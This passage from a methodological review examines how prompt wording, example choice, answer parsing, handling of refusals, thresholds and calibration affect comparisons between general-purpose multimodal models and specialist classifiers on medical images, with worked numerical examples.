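| Is this image abnormal? | 51 (10) | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 15 (84) | 72 | 64 | 50 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 41 (45) | 76 | 55 | 50 |

MedGemma gave 19 more correct answers when "No pneumonia" was listed before "Pneumonia" than when the order was reversed. Based on the F1 scores that McLaughlin and colleagues report, it found 25 of the 50 pneumonia cases with "No pneumonia" first and 6 with "Pneumonia" first. It had no false alarms in either order.

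LLaVA-Med's accuracy stayed at 50% in all six versions, even though all 100 answers reversed. Its F1 scores show that it answered "no pneumonia" for every image in both multiple-choice versions and gave the positive answer for every image in the other four.

The one-word instruction changed which model did better. Averaged over all four tasks, MedGemma got 68% right with the instruction and Gemma got 45%. Without it, Gemma still got 45%, but MedGemma fell to 36% because it refused to answer 38% of the time.

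These are small models, and larger ones seem steadier. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether brain MRI scans from 90 patients showed a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which has spread from elsewhere. They then swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt. On scans taken with a contrast agent, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 6.7%, Qwen3-VL-32B for 14.4% and MedGemma 27B for 59.1%. MedGemma's result suggests that neither medical training nor size alone guarantees stability.

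The prompt in this study also allowed "unsure" as an answer. To test whether models would use it, Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice on which experts had marked the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist who checked 30 of these reduced scans answered "unsure" for all of them. GPT-5.4 did so for 73% of the contrast scans, and for 80% when the prompt told it to choose "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient. That extra instruction hardly changed its answers on complete scans. Studies should therefore report whether the prompt only allowed models to abstain or also told them to do so when the evidence was insufficient.

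### Choosing the example images

Few-shot prompts also require a choice of examples, which can matter more than whether any are included. *Synergizing Discriminative Exemplars and Self-Refined Experience for MLLM-based In-Context Learning* (2026) reports results on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of bowel tissue. A multimodal model scored 34.7% with no examples, 31.6% with random ones, and 83.6% with the labelled images most similar to the one being classified.

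The 83.6% is partly due to a separate, fine-tuned image network that selected the similar images. If that network groups tissue types well, most of the examples will already have the right label, and the multimodal model can do well by copying it. A useful control would skip the multimodal model and take the most common label among the selected examples.

*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) warns that the nearest images, when used as examples, may be redundant or may resemble the new image in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. The order of the examples also matters. In a test on 69 medical problems, *SMMILE* (2025) found a recency bias, meaning that the last examples in the prompt have the most influence.

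Adding examples doesn't always help. In the image-alignment study, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 23 points. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on unusual anatomy and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse on unusual images than on typical ones after seeing one example of each. A few-shot result from a single set of examples is therefore weak evidence about few-shot prompting in general.

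### Reasoning before the answer

*Hybrid Vision Transformer–CNN Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Cell Type Classification* (Hasan, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt with trained classifiers at sorting about 600 microscope images into three types of cell used in Alzheimer's research. The few-shot prompt included three to five labelled examples, and the step-by-step prompt told the model to reason through intermediate steps before choosing a cell type.

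| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.4% | 31.9% | 35.1% |

DeiT-Small, a trained image classifier, scored 57.4%, and a larger classifier that combined it with a convolutional network scored 61.0%. GPT-5 scored 6 points below DeiT-Small with the zero-shot prompt and 1 point above it with the step-by-step prompt. Its gap to the best classifier shrank from 10 points to 2, and a 2-point difference is too small to mean much with so few images.

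Always choosing the most common cell type would be right for about 53% of the images. GPT-5 was still using the images, because even zero-shot its average sensitivity over the three types was 51%, compared with 33% for always choosing the same type.

Six convolutional networks were also tested and scored only 32% to 35%. Hasan and colleagues blame the small amount of data, but the same networks had scored 63% to 66% on validation images from the same collection. A drop that large more likely comes from an error in the test than from a lack of data, so GPT-5's lead over these networks is weak evidence that it is the better model.

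Many newer models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't tell them to, and users can set the level of reasoning effort. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 at five settings on 720 cases. The model's accuracy was 49.6% with no reasoning, 52.9% at low effort, 54.4% at medium, 53.3% at high and 54.9% at the highest setting. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of difficult cases, GPT-5 scored 25% at low and medium effort and 26% at high effort, while the average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

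Models left on their default settings can differ in how much they reason. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, while GPT-5.4 defaults to none. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 without changing the rest of the script therefore brings a new model, more reasoning and, as described earlier, a larger picture limit all at once.

### One prompt for every model, or one for each

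Most studies give every model the same prompt, but this can be unfair because the prompt may happen to suit one model better. In *TongueBench*, Meng and colleagues tried a plain prompt and a longer one that defined the tongue signs and told the model to check its answer for contradictions. The longer prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score by 3.7 points and lowered GPT-5.3's by 1.1, so the choice of prompt changed the gap between them by nearly 5 points.

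This problem is older than image-reading models. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that prompts for text models don't carry over well from one model to another, and criticised tests that use a single shared prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models with several kinds of prompt on seven text benchmarks. Using each model's best prompt instead of the standard one changed the ranking on five of the benchmarks. On a set of medical calculations, o3-mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but the best prompts put Claude slightly ahead, 35.3% to 34.7%. Most of Claude's gain came from an instruction to reason step by step, which o3-mini does anyway.

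An alternative is to tune a prompt for each model. Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Triage*, using software that rewrites the instructions, adds examples, or does both, and keeps the version that scores best. They tuned prompts for ten models with downloadable weights on five medical tasks, using 500 labelled examples each time, and then tested the prompts on other images.

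On endoscopy images with the original prompt, MedGemma 4B had an F1 score of 26.1% and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 18.0%. After tuning with the method that worked best for both, MedGemma scored 24.8% and Qwen 30.1%. The reversal is uncertain because Qwen's result varied a lot across the three tuning runs.

Some of the gains probably have little to do with reading images. MedGemma's accuracy at classifying skin tone rose from 1.9% to 65.7%, but guessing among the three options would have scored about 33%. The options were the codes "12", "34" and "56", each standing for a pair of skin types. A tuned prompt that Singhvi and colleagues print for another model explains these codes at length, and MedGemma may simply have needed the same explanation.

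Tuned prompts can also overfit, meaning they fit the tuning images too closely and do worse on new ones. One of the tuned chest X-ray prompts includes "In this case, the image showed increased opacity", which refers to a single training image and could mislead the model about other patients. MedGemma's scores fell on three of the five tasks, whichever tuning method Singhvi and colleagues used.

Overfitting is worse when researchers choose the prompt by its score on the test images. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on the same 100 test images. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 78% by luck. Prompts for the same model usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Singhvi and colleagues' headline figure, a median improvement of 53% relative to the original score, has a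 mild form of this problem because it uses, for each model and task, whichever of the four tuning methods did best on the test images.

Classifier developers already have a solution, which is to make such choices on validation images. Haupt and colleagues used separate images to set their classifier's threshold, and they could have used the same ones to choose a prompt for each general-purpose model. For prompts, the procedure would be:

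1. Set aside labelled development images from patients who are not in the test.
2. Give every model the same budget, such as 200 development images and 15 attempts at a prompt.
3. Fix the prompt, the examples and the reasoning effort, then run the test.

Aali and colleagues come close to this. Their tuning software made 16 attempts with one method and 13 with another, scored them on at most 100 validation questions, and never used the test questions.

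The budget has to include labelled images, because a prompt tuned on 500 labelled images is no longer zero-shot. The specialist model should be trained on the same 500 images, which can be enough to produce a good classifier, as they were for the lymph node images.

Readers also need the exact wording of the prompts, which many papers leave out. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024. Only 41% gave their full prompts, and 26% gave none.

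Tuning the prompt suits a hospital that will choose one prompt and keep it. Patients ask in their own words, so for them the spread of scores over many ordinary wordings is more informative than the best score. Researchers should report the score for each wording, because a range alone can mislead. In McLaughlin and colleagues' pneumonia test, MedGemma got between 56 and 76 images right, depending on the wording, and LLaVA between 50 and 64. MedGemma did better with all six wordings, but the overlapping ranges alone could suggest that the better model depends on the prompt.

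## Turning a written answer into a score

A general-purpose model's written answer can be much harder to score than a classifier's number. If the prompt asks whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia and allows only "yes" or "no", the model might still write any of these:

- "Yes."
- "There is a hazy area in the right lower lung, which could be pneumonia or a partial collapse."
- "I can't interpret medical images. Please ask a doctor."
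- "Final answer: positive"
- "The large heart and the fluid suggest heart failure."

Only "Yes" follows the instruction. The other replies hedge, refuse, break the format or name a disease that wasn't in the question. Researchers need a rule for scoring each case, and their choice of rule can determine which model scores higher.

### Ways of reading an answer

Enforced structured output prevents most format problems by blocking any token that would break a set format, such as a field that can contain only "yes" or "no". Its typical error is a forced choice. A model that would otherwise have hedged or refused must output one of the two words, which is then scored as a diagnosis.

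A required answer format can still let a model decline to answer. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions and required replies in JSON, a standard layout of named fields. GPT-5 sometimes left the answer field empty, with a note that the figure hadn't been provided. Replies in the correct layout can also be invalid. MedGemma 4B sometimes gave labels that weren't among the options.

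A fixed-phrase rule, which scores only text marked in a set way, is simpler. In *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) told models to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and scored only what was in the box. A rule like this seldom picks up text that isn't the model's answer. Its typical error is to miss a correct answer written elsewhere.

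Pattern matching searches the reply for several forms of answer. Xun and colleagues' program tries seven rules in order, including searches for the full text of an option, a letter at the start, and a letter in brackets at the end. The typical error is to find a match that isn't there or miss a real one. For example, a search for "pneumothorax" also finds "no pneumothorax". Xun and colleagues' program also removes decimal points, so "9.0" becomes "90" and doesn't match "9", although this rarely matters because the official answers are whole digits. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser that assumes English decimal points, so it can misread French and German numbers.

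These errors don't affect all models equally. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers from 36 models on 15 text tasks with pattern matching and with a more reliable method, a large language model that agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and dropped it about 18 places in the ranking, but barely changed Gemma 3 27B's accuracy.

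Only half a point of Qwen's loss came from answers that the parser couldn't find. The rest came from answers that it found but didn't match to the right option, so scores can be wrong even when the parsing success rate is high. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares the same two models on a general knowledge exam and reports that Gemma was ahead with pattern matching, but Qwen was ahead when people or a language model read the answers.

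A second language model can work as a reader, which extracts the answer from a reply, or as a judge, which decides whether the reply is correct. Readers can be very accurate. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 extracted answers and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the reader missed that the tested model had changed its answer partway through, which is probably the typical reader error.

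A judge's typical error is to accept a reply that resembles the reference answer but gets an important detail wrong, such as the side of the body. Small judges can be too inaccurate to use. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests on the general knowledge exam, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters correctly judged 50.2% of answers, while the 14-billion version correctly judged 98.6%. Size doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. JudgeLM, a 33-billion-parameter model built for judging, correctly judged only 66.6%.

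Judges also disagree more when there is no single right answer. *MMPCBench* (2026) had three models rate replies to flawed questions. GPT-5.2 rated replies that corrected the flaw 1.28 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro rated them 1.79. People agreed with the model ratings 73% of the time. A study that uses one judge to score free-text diagnoses could therefore get a different result with another judge.

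Checking a sample of answers by hand is the best protection against parsing errors. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 responses and found that its parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with 0.9% false positives. The sample should include enough answers from each model, since a parser that works well on most models may fail on one that phrases its answers differently. If 100 answers from a model contain no parsing errors, the parser's true error rate on that model could still be as high as about 3%.

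### MedVision's strict and assisted parsers

In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better parser can recover on medical images. They tested 18 models with downloadable weights on drawing boxes around organs and lesions, estimating tumour size, and measuring angles and distances. They instructed each model to put its final numbers between two tags.

The strict parser read only the text between the tags. The assisted parser also used a language model, Gemma 4 31B, to look for answers elsewhere in the reply. The table shows how often each parser found a complete answer.

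| Task | Strict parser | Assisted parser |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (boxes) | 92.2% | 98.6% |
| Tumour or lesion size | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| Angles and distances | 79.0% | 93.9% |

An obvious danger is that Gemma might invent a measurement, or improve a bad one. Yao and colleagues guarded against this in several ways:

- Gemma saw only the reply, without the image or the correct answer.
- It had to quote the sentence containing the answer, and a program checked that the sentence was in the reply.
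- The program then took the numbers from the reply itself and rejected them if they differed from the ones Gemma had reported.
- If the strict parser had already found an answer, that answer stayed.

The results therefore can't include a number that the tested model never wrote. Gemma could still quote the wrong sentence, such as one with an intermediate length, so checks by hand are still necessary. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the tested models, but its success rate on angles and distances was 94.6% with both parsers, so there is no sign that its parsing favoured its own answers.

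The gains varied widely between models. On angles and distances, Qwen2.5-VL 32B rose from 9.2% to 99.6%, while MedGemma 27B rose from 44.0% to 68.0%. Yao and colleagues had fine-tuned their own model on answers in the required format, and it scored 100% with both parsers. With the strict parser alone, some of its lead would have come from putting the answer in the right place.

Qwen2.5-VL 32B answered nearly every time, although the strict parser had made it look unable to answer. Its answers were usually wrong, with only 6.3% of its distances and 1.0% of its angles within 10% of the correct value.

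### Matching a diagnosis to a fixed list

A model answering an open question can also describe a disease in words that aren't on the list of labels. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected spoken interpretations of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees. These contained 59 distinct findings, which the researchers mapped to the 14 labels of the CheXpert chest X-ray collection. For example, they mapped "pulmonary edema" and "pulmonary vascular congestion" to Edema, and "infiltrate" and "reticular pattern" to Lung Opacity.

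Mapping answers to labels makes them comparable but loses distinctions. Congested blood vessels in the lungs can precede edema (fluid in the lung tissue), so a map that treats congestion as edema gives a model that reports only congestion credit for a more advanced finding. A stricter map would count the same reply as a miss. The opposite problem occurs when an answer is more specific than the label. If the reference label is Lung Opacity and the model writes "pneumonia", whoever designs the map has to decide whether naming a likely cause of the opacity counts as reporting the opacity.

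Sharma and colleagues also used pattern matching to turn models' free-text interpretations into labels. On 300 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right on 1.3% of the abnormal images and 58.0% of the normal ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model classified nearly all the images as normal, but in that case it should also have been right on nearly all the normal ones. It may have reported diseases in some normal images, or the pattern matching may have failed to recognise some of its answers. A count of the replies that matched no label would help distinguish these explanations.

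Putting the list of labels in the prompt avoids much of this. It makes the task easier, because the model chooses among 14 options instead of naming a disease unaided, but it is fair because a classifier has the same list built in. Researchers who want open diagnoses should write the map from answers to labels before seeing the results, use the same map for every model, and report how many answers it didn't cover.

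### What to do with the failures

No parser can score every reply. Suppose a general-purpose model and a specialist model each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 images. The specialist gets 770 right. The general-purpose model refuses 60 times, gives 40 unreadable answers, and gets 750 of the other 900 right.

| Treatment of the 100 failures | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
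| Count as errors (worst case) | 750/1,000 = 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Replace with random guesses | 800/1,000 = 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Exclude | 750/900 = 83.3% | 77.0% |
| Count as correct (best case) | 850/1,000 = 85.0% | 77.0% |

The specialist wins if failures count as errors and loses if the researchers exclude them. The general-purpose model scores 75% in the worst case and 85% in the best, so these results alone can't establish which model is better at the task. If the specialist had scored 86%, it would have won under every rule.

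A better parser narrows the range. If an assisted parser recovers all 40 unreadable answers and 33 of them are right, only the 60 refusals remain unscored, and the range becomes 78.3% to 84.3%. The general-purpose model is then ahead even at the bottom of the range, although a lead of 1.3 points on 1,000 images could easily be due to chance.

Failures have a larger effect if they are concentrated in one group. Suppose 200 of the patients are ill, and 50 of the 100 failures are among them. If the model finds the disease in 120 of the other 150 ill patients, its sensitivity is 60% if failures count as errors and 80% if they are excluded.

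Researchers use all of these rules. *ABCD* (2026) picks a random option when its parser finds no answer, which on a yes-or-no task would give a model half a mark per failure on average. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes unreadable answers, on the grounds that they come from problems with the model, such as contradictory answers or endlessly repeated characters. That seems a better reason to count them as errors, since excluding them hides those problems.

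Excluding failures can make a model that rarely gives a usable answer look accurate. When McLaughlin and colleagues asked directly about pneumonia, Gemma 3 4B gave a usable answer for only 16 of the 100 X-rays. Its accuracy is 15% if failures count as errors and 94% if they are excluded, compared with 72% for MedGemma.

Many answers can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images, while Google's models answered at least 99%. Each model was scored only on the cases it answered, and counting missing answers as zero would cut Claude's scores by about a third. Anthropic's image limit is now higher for most models, so this failure would be rarer today.

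Specialist models can also fail to answer if they do more than classify. Yao and colleagues compared their own fine-tuned multimodal model with BiomedParse, a specialist that outlines structures in medical images, using a program to calculate each tumour's size from the outline. BiomedParse produced a usable size for 66.4% of the images, and the multimodal model for 100%. Leaving out failures, the average error was 52% for BiomedParse and 26% for the multimodal model. Yao and colleagues conclude that their model did substantially better, and on average error it did. But BiomedParse was within 10% of the correct size on 36.4% of all images, failures included, compared with 23.5% for the multimodal model.

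### The JMed48k rule and its forced-guess test

Xun and colleagues state that they count refusals, unreadable answers, software errors and missing answers as wrong. Every model is therefore scored on the same questions, and none can raise its accuracy by declining the hard ones.

The rule that refusals count as errors also affected the test of how much the images helped. Without the images, GPT-5 refused to answer 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%. Counting a sensible refusal as an error lowers the score without images, which makes the images seem more helpful than they were.

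Xun and colleagues asked 746 of the refused questions again, telling the models they could guess, to find out whether they could have answered. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, not far above the roughly 20% expected from guessing, so the models mostly did need the image. The table shows how many points of accuracy the images added under three ways of treating the refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
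|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Fill in the accuracy from the forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |
| Exclude | 17.0 | 12.2 |

The two models seem to benefit equally from images under the main rule, but GPT-5 benefits more under the other two. Filling in the forced-guess accuracy probably gives the best estimate, because excluding the refused questions removes many of those where the image matters most.

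### Which rule is fair

For someone choosing a finished tool, failures should count against the model. If a model gives no usable answer for 10% of X-rays, a doctor has to read those X-rays without its help, whatever the reason. But the test should include any remedy the finished tool would have, such as an assisted parser or a second attempt. Xun and colleagues count even a server timeout as a wrong answer, which is harsh, since a user would try again. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* allowed up to five attempts when a model didn't respond because of high demand.

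Format failures and refusals caused by the provider's policy reveal little about how well a model reads images. To compare visual ability, researchers should recover as many answers as they can with an assisted parser, ask for a guess where the model refused, and report the score twice, with any answers still missing counted first as all wrong and then as all right.

Outright refusals may now be too rare to matter in many studies. On open-ended, text-only medical questions, *HealMed* (2026) found refusals in 0.44% of GPT-4o's answers, 0.06% of GPT-5.4's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. Images and unusual prompts could still produce more refusals, as they did with Gemma 3 4B.

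A refusal can also be the right response, for example when the image is too blurred to read or shows the wrong part of the body. A plain classifier has no way to refuse, and the image-only system in the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues reported findings in a photograph of a cat. A test with only usable images penalises unnecessary refusals but never rewards necessary ones. Adding some unusable images would correct this, as long as the researchers report refusals for the two groups separately. *MMPCBench* does something similar with flawed questions, of which models refused between 3.5% and 13.6%. It recommends reading those rates together with the rate of unfounded refusals on valid questions.

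If a study excludes failures, the specialist should be allowed to skip images too. In the worked example, it could leave out the 100 images whose scores are closest to its threshold, where it is most likely to be wrong. If it had been right on 55 of those, its accuracy on the other 900 would be 715/900, or 79.4%. The general-purpose model would still be ahead at 83.3%, but its lead would shrink from 6.3 points to 3.9.

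## Thresholds, several images per patient, and chance

Even when every written answer is a clear "yes" or "no", a general-purpose model has only one operating point, while a classifier's developers can choose among many by changing its threshold. In the wrist study, Haupt and colleagues chose the classifier's threshold by maximising Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Maximising J also maximises balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, so the classifier's threshold suited the way the study scored the models.

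A balanced accuracy near 50% can mean that a model can't tell the two groups apart, or that it can but answers "yes" far too often or too rarely. In the image-alignment study by Callaghan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 probably answered "misaligned" too rarely. On blended images without examples, it accepted every aligned pair but caught only 9.6% of the misaligned ones. With two labelled examples in the prompt, it got 92.3% of both groups right. The examples may have taught it something about the images, but much of the change was probably in how much misalignment it required before answering "misaligned".

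### Is the point below the curve?

A single point can be compared with a classifier by using the classifier's sensitivity at the same false-positive rate. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 85.6% of the children without a fracture, so its sensitivity should be compared with the share of fractures the classifier finds when it also flags 85.6% of those children.

The classifier's published operating point is enough for a cautious estimate. It found 74.8% of the fractures and flagged 10.6% of the other children. Suppose someone changes a random 84% of its "no" answers to "yes". Its false-positive rate rises to 85.6% and its sensitivity to 95.9%. GPT-4o's sensitivity was 85.4%, about 10 points lower, so its point lies below the classifier's curve. In general, if the classifier has sensitivity $r$ and false-positive rate $f_0$, this adjustment gives it the following sensitivity at a higher rate $f$:

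$$r + (1-r)\,\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

The result is about 80% at the false-positive rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose actual sensitivities were 29% and 40%, respectively.

The comparison is harder when the general-purpose model has fewer false alarms than the specialist model. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) tested Queen of Hearts, a neural network trained to recognise a blocked heart artery from a picture of an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). Of the 36 ECGs, 24 came from patients with a blocked artery. ChatGPT and Gemini read each ECG five times, and the table shows their majority answers and those of five emergency specialists.

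| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 95.8% | 66.7% | 0.96 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 54.2% | 91.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3% | 50.0% | 0.62 |
| Emergency specialists | 66.7% | 91.7% | – |

ChatGPT had the better specificity and Queen of Hearts the better sensitivity, so the two points alone don't settle which is better. The AUROC helps. A curve never goes down as the false-positive rate rises, so the area above it is at least $f$ times the share of patients missed at $f$. This means that

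$$\text{sensitivity at } f \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{f}$$

ChatGPT's false-positive rate was 8.3%. At that rate, Queen of Hearts, with an AUROC of 0.962, must have a sensitivity of at least 54%, the same as ChatGPT's. Because 54% is the minimum, ChatGPT's point is probably below the Queen of Hearts ROC curve. The specialists had a sensitivity of 66.7% at the same false-positive rate, and telling whether their point is above or below the curve would require the curve itself.

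### Three ways to get a score from a general-purpose model

Researchers can also plot a curve for a general-purpose model if they can get a graded score from it. They can ask the model how confident it is, read the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or repeat the question and count the "yes" answers.

**Stated confidence.** Haupt and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. They turned it into a fracture score by keeping the number for a "yes", subtracting it from 100 for a "no", and dividing by 100, so a "no" with confidence 80 becomes 0.20. The AUROC was 0.518 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.493 for GPT-4o and 0.488 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are all close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so a different threshold on these scores would not have made any of the models perform well. Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and Claude's average confidence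 was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

Another problem with GPT-4o's figure is that the model mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the number were the chance of a fracture rather than confidence in the answer. The conversion turns a "no" with confidence 10 into a score of 0.90. Using the raw number would have made more sense, but it probably wouldn't have helped much, because the number mostly repeated the model's yes-or-no answer, which was no better than chance.

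Some newer models do better. In the ECG study, ChatGPT 5.2 reached an AUROC of 0.81 with the same kind of score, averaged over its five runs. Its majority "yes" or "no" answers alone would give 0.73, because the AUROC of a binary answer equals its balanced accuracy. Most of the gain probably came from repeating the runs, since ChatGPT's stated confidence was nearly the same when it was right (75.1% on average) as when it was wrong (72.7%). If a model's confidence is always 75%, its average score depends only on how many of the five runs gave a "yes".

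*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among their answers over 20 runs on 94 multiple-choice cases. It also tested a combined score, the share of runs that gave a particular answer multiplied by the average confidence in that answer. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one.

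| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Agreement over 20 runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With 94 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1. Han and colleagues also devised the combined score on these same cases, so it needs testing on new ones. The large gain for Gemini 3 Pro is still good evidence that a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect its uncertainty.

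Repeating questions is slow; twenty runs of GPT-5 took about half an hour per case. It is also useful only if the model chooses tokens with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Haupt and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so repeating their questions would have produced nearly identical answers.

Some software lets researchers read the probabilities from which a language model picks its next token. Suppose the options are "A" for yes and "B" for no, and the model gives 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B" and the rest to other tokens. The score for "yes" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Erickson and Salehi used this method on models with downloadable weights, with reasoning turned off where possible. They note that many companies restrict access to the probabilities of models they host.

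Their results show that a model can rank scans well and still often answer wrongly. Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of 0.989 at identifying which of four types of brain MRI a scan was, but it chose the right type only 61.5% of the time. It never answered "FLAIR", one of the four types. It gave FLAIR a higher probability on FLAIR scans than on other scans, but it usually gave T2, another type, an even higher one. Clef, a model fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B to give a probability for each option, had almost the same AUROC, 0.992, and was right 88.8% of the time. A study that reported only accuracy would show a 27-point gap between two models that ranked the scans almost equally well.

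Erickson and Salehi suggest using a few hundred labelled cases per task to set thresholds. Researchers could then choose an operating point for a general-purpose model, as they can for the classifier.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the $N$ answers into groups $b$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the group sizes $n_b$:

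$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are correct, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for telling patients apart. A model that gives 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A score can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, and labelled cases can then be used to recalibrate it without changing the ranking.

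Models' stated confidence is usually too high. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested six models with downloadable weights on brain MRI, and the models' average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%. The most accurate model, Gemma 4 12B, was also the most confident when wrong. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports that, on patients' own skin photographs, Gemini 3 Flash's diagnoses with the top confidence rating matched those of at least one of three dermatologists only 67% of the time.

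Calibration also differs a lot between models. For chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) gives an ECE of 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. The size of such gaps depends on the measure. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a test on mouth diseases, Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.251 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.083. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), were nearly equal at 0.104 and 0.109. The Brier score also rewards a model for being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which can make up for poor calibration.

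A warning in the prompt doesn't seem to help much. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, told four small models that they would be punished for confident wrong answers, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose for three of them. Further training works better. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, reduced the calibration error of MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B by at least 60% without lowering their accuracy.

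Leaving out unanswered cases can distort AUROC and calibration error as well as accuracy. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) screened 20 models on brain scans. LLaMA 3.2 11B had the highest AUROC, 0.949, and one of the lowest calibration errors, 0.094, but it declined to diagnose 86% of the images and had an accuracy of 2.4%. The calibration figures exclude declined images, and the AUROC probably does too.

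### Several images per patient

The children in the wrist study had 2.3 radiographs each on average, and one positive radiograph made the child positive. This rule changes sensitivity and specificity a great deal. Suppose a model has sensitivity $r$ and specificity $s$ on a single image, and a patient has $k$ images on which the model's errors are independent. A healthy patient gets a "no" only if all $k$ answers are "no", which has a probability of $s^k$. An ill patient gets a "no" only if the model misses the disease on every image, which has a probability of $(1-r)^k$. For the whole patient,

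$$\text{specificity} = s^k, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1-(1-r)^k$$

Here is the effect on a model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity per image, if the disease is visible on every image:

| Images per patient | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 72.9% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% |

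GPT-4o's specificity of 0.144 per child implies a specificity of about $0.144^{1/2.3} = 0.43$ per image. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 0.57 per image. GPT-4o would therefore have answered "yes" to about 57% of the radiographs in both groups, so tossing a slightly biased coin once per radiograph would produce the same results.

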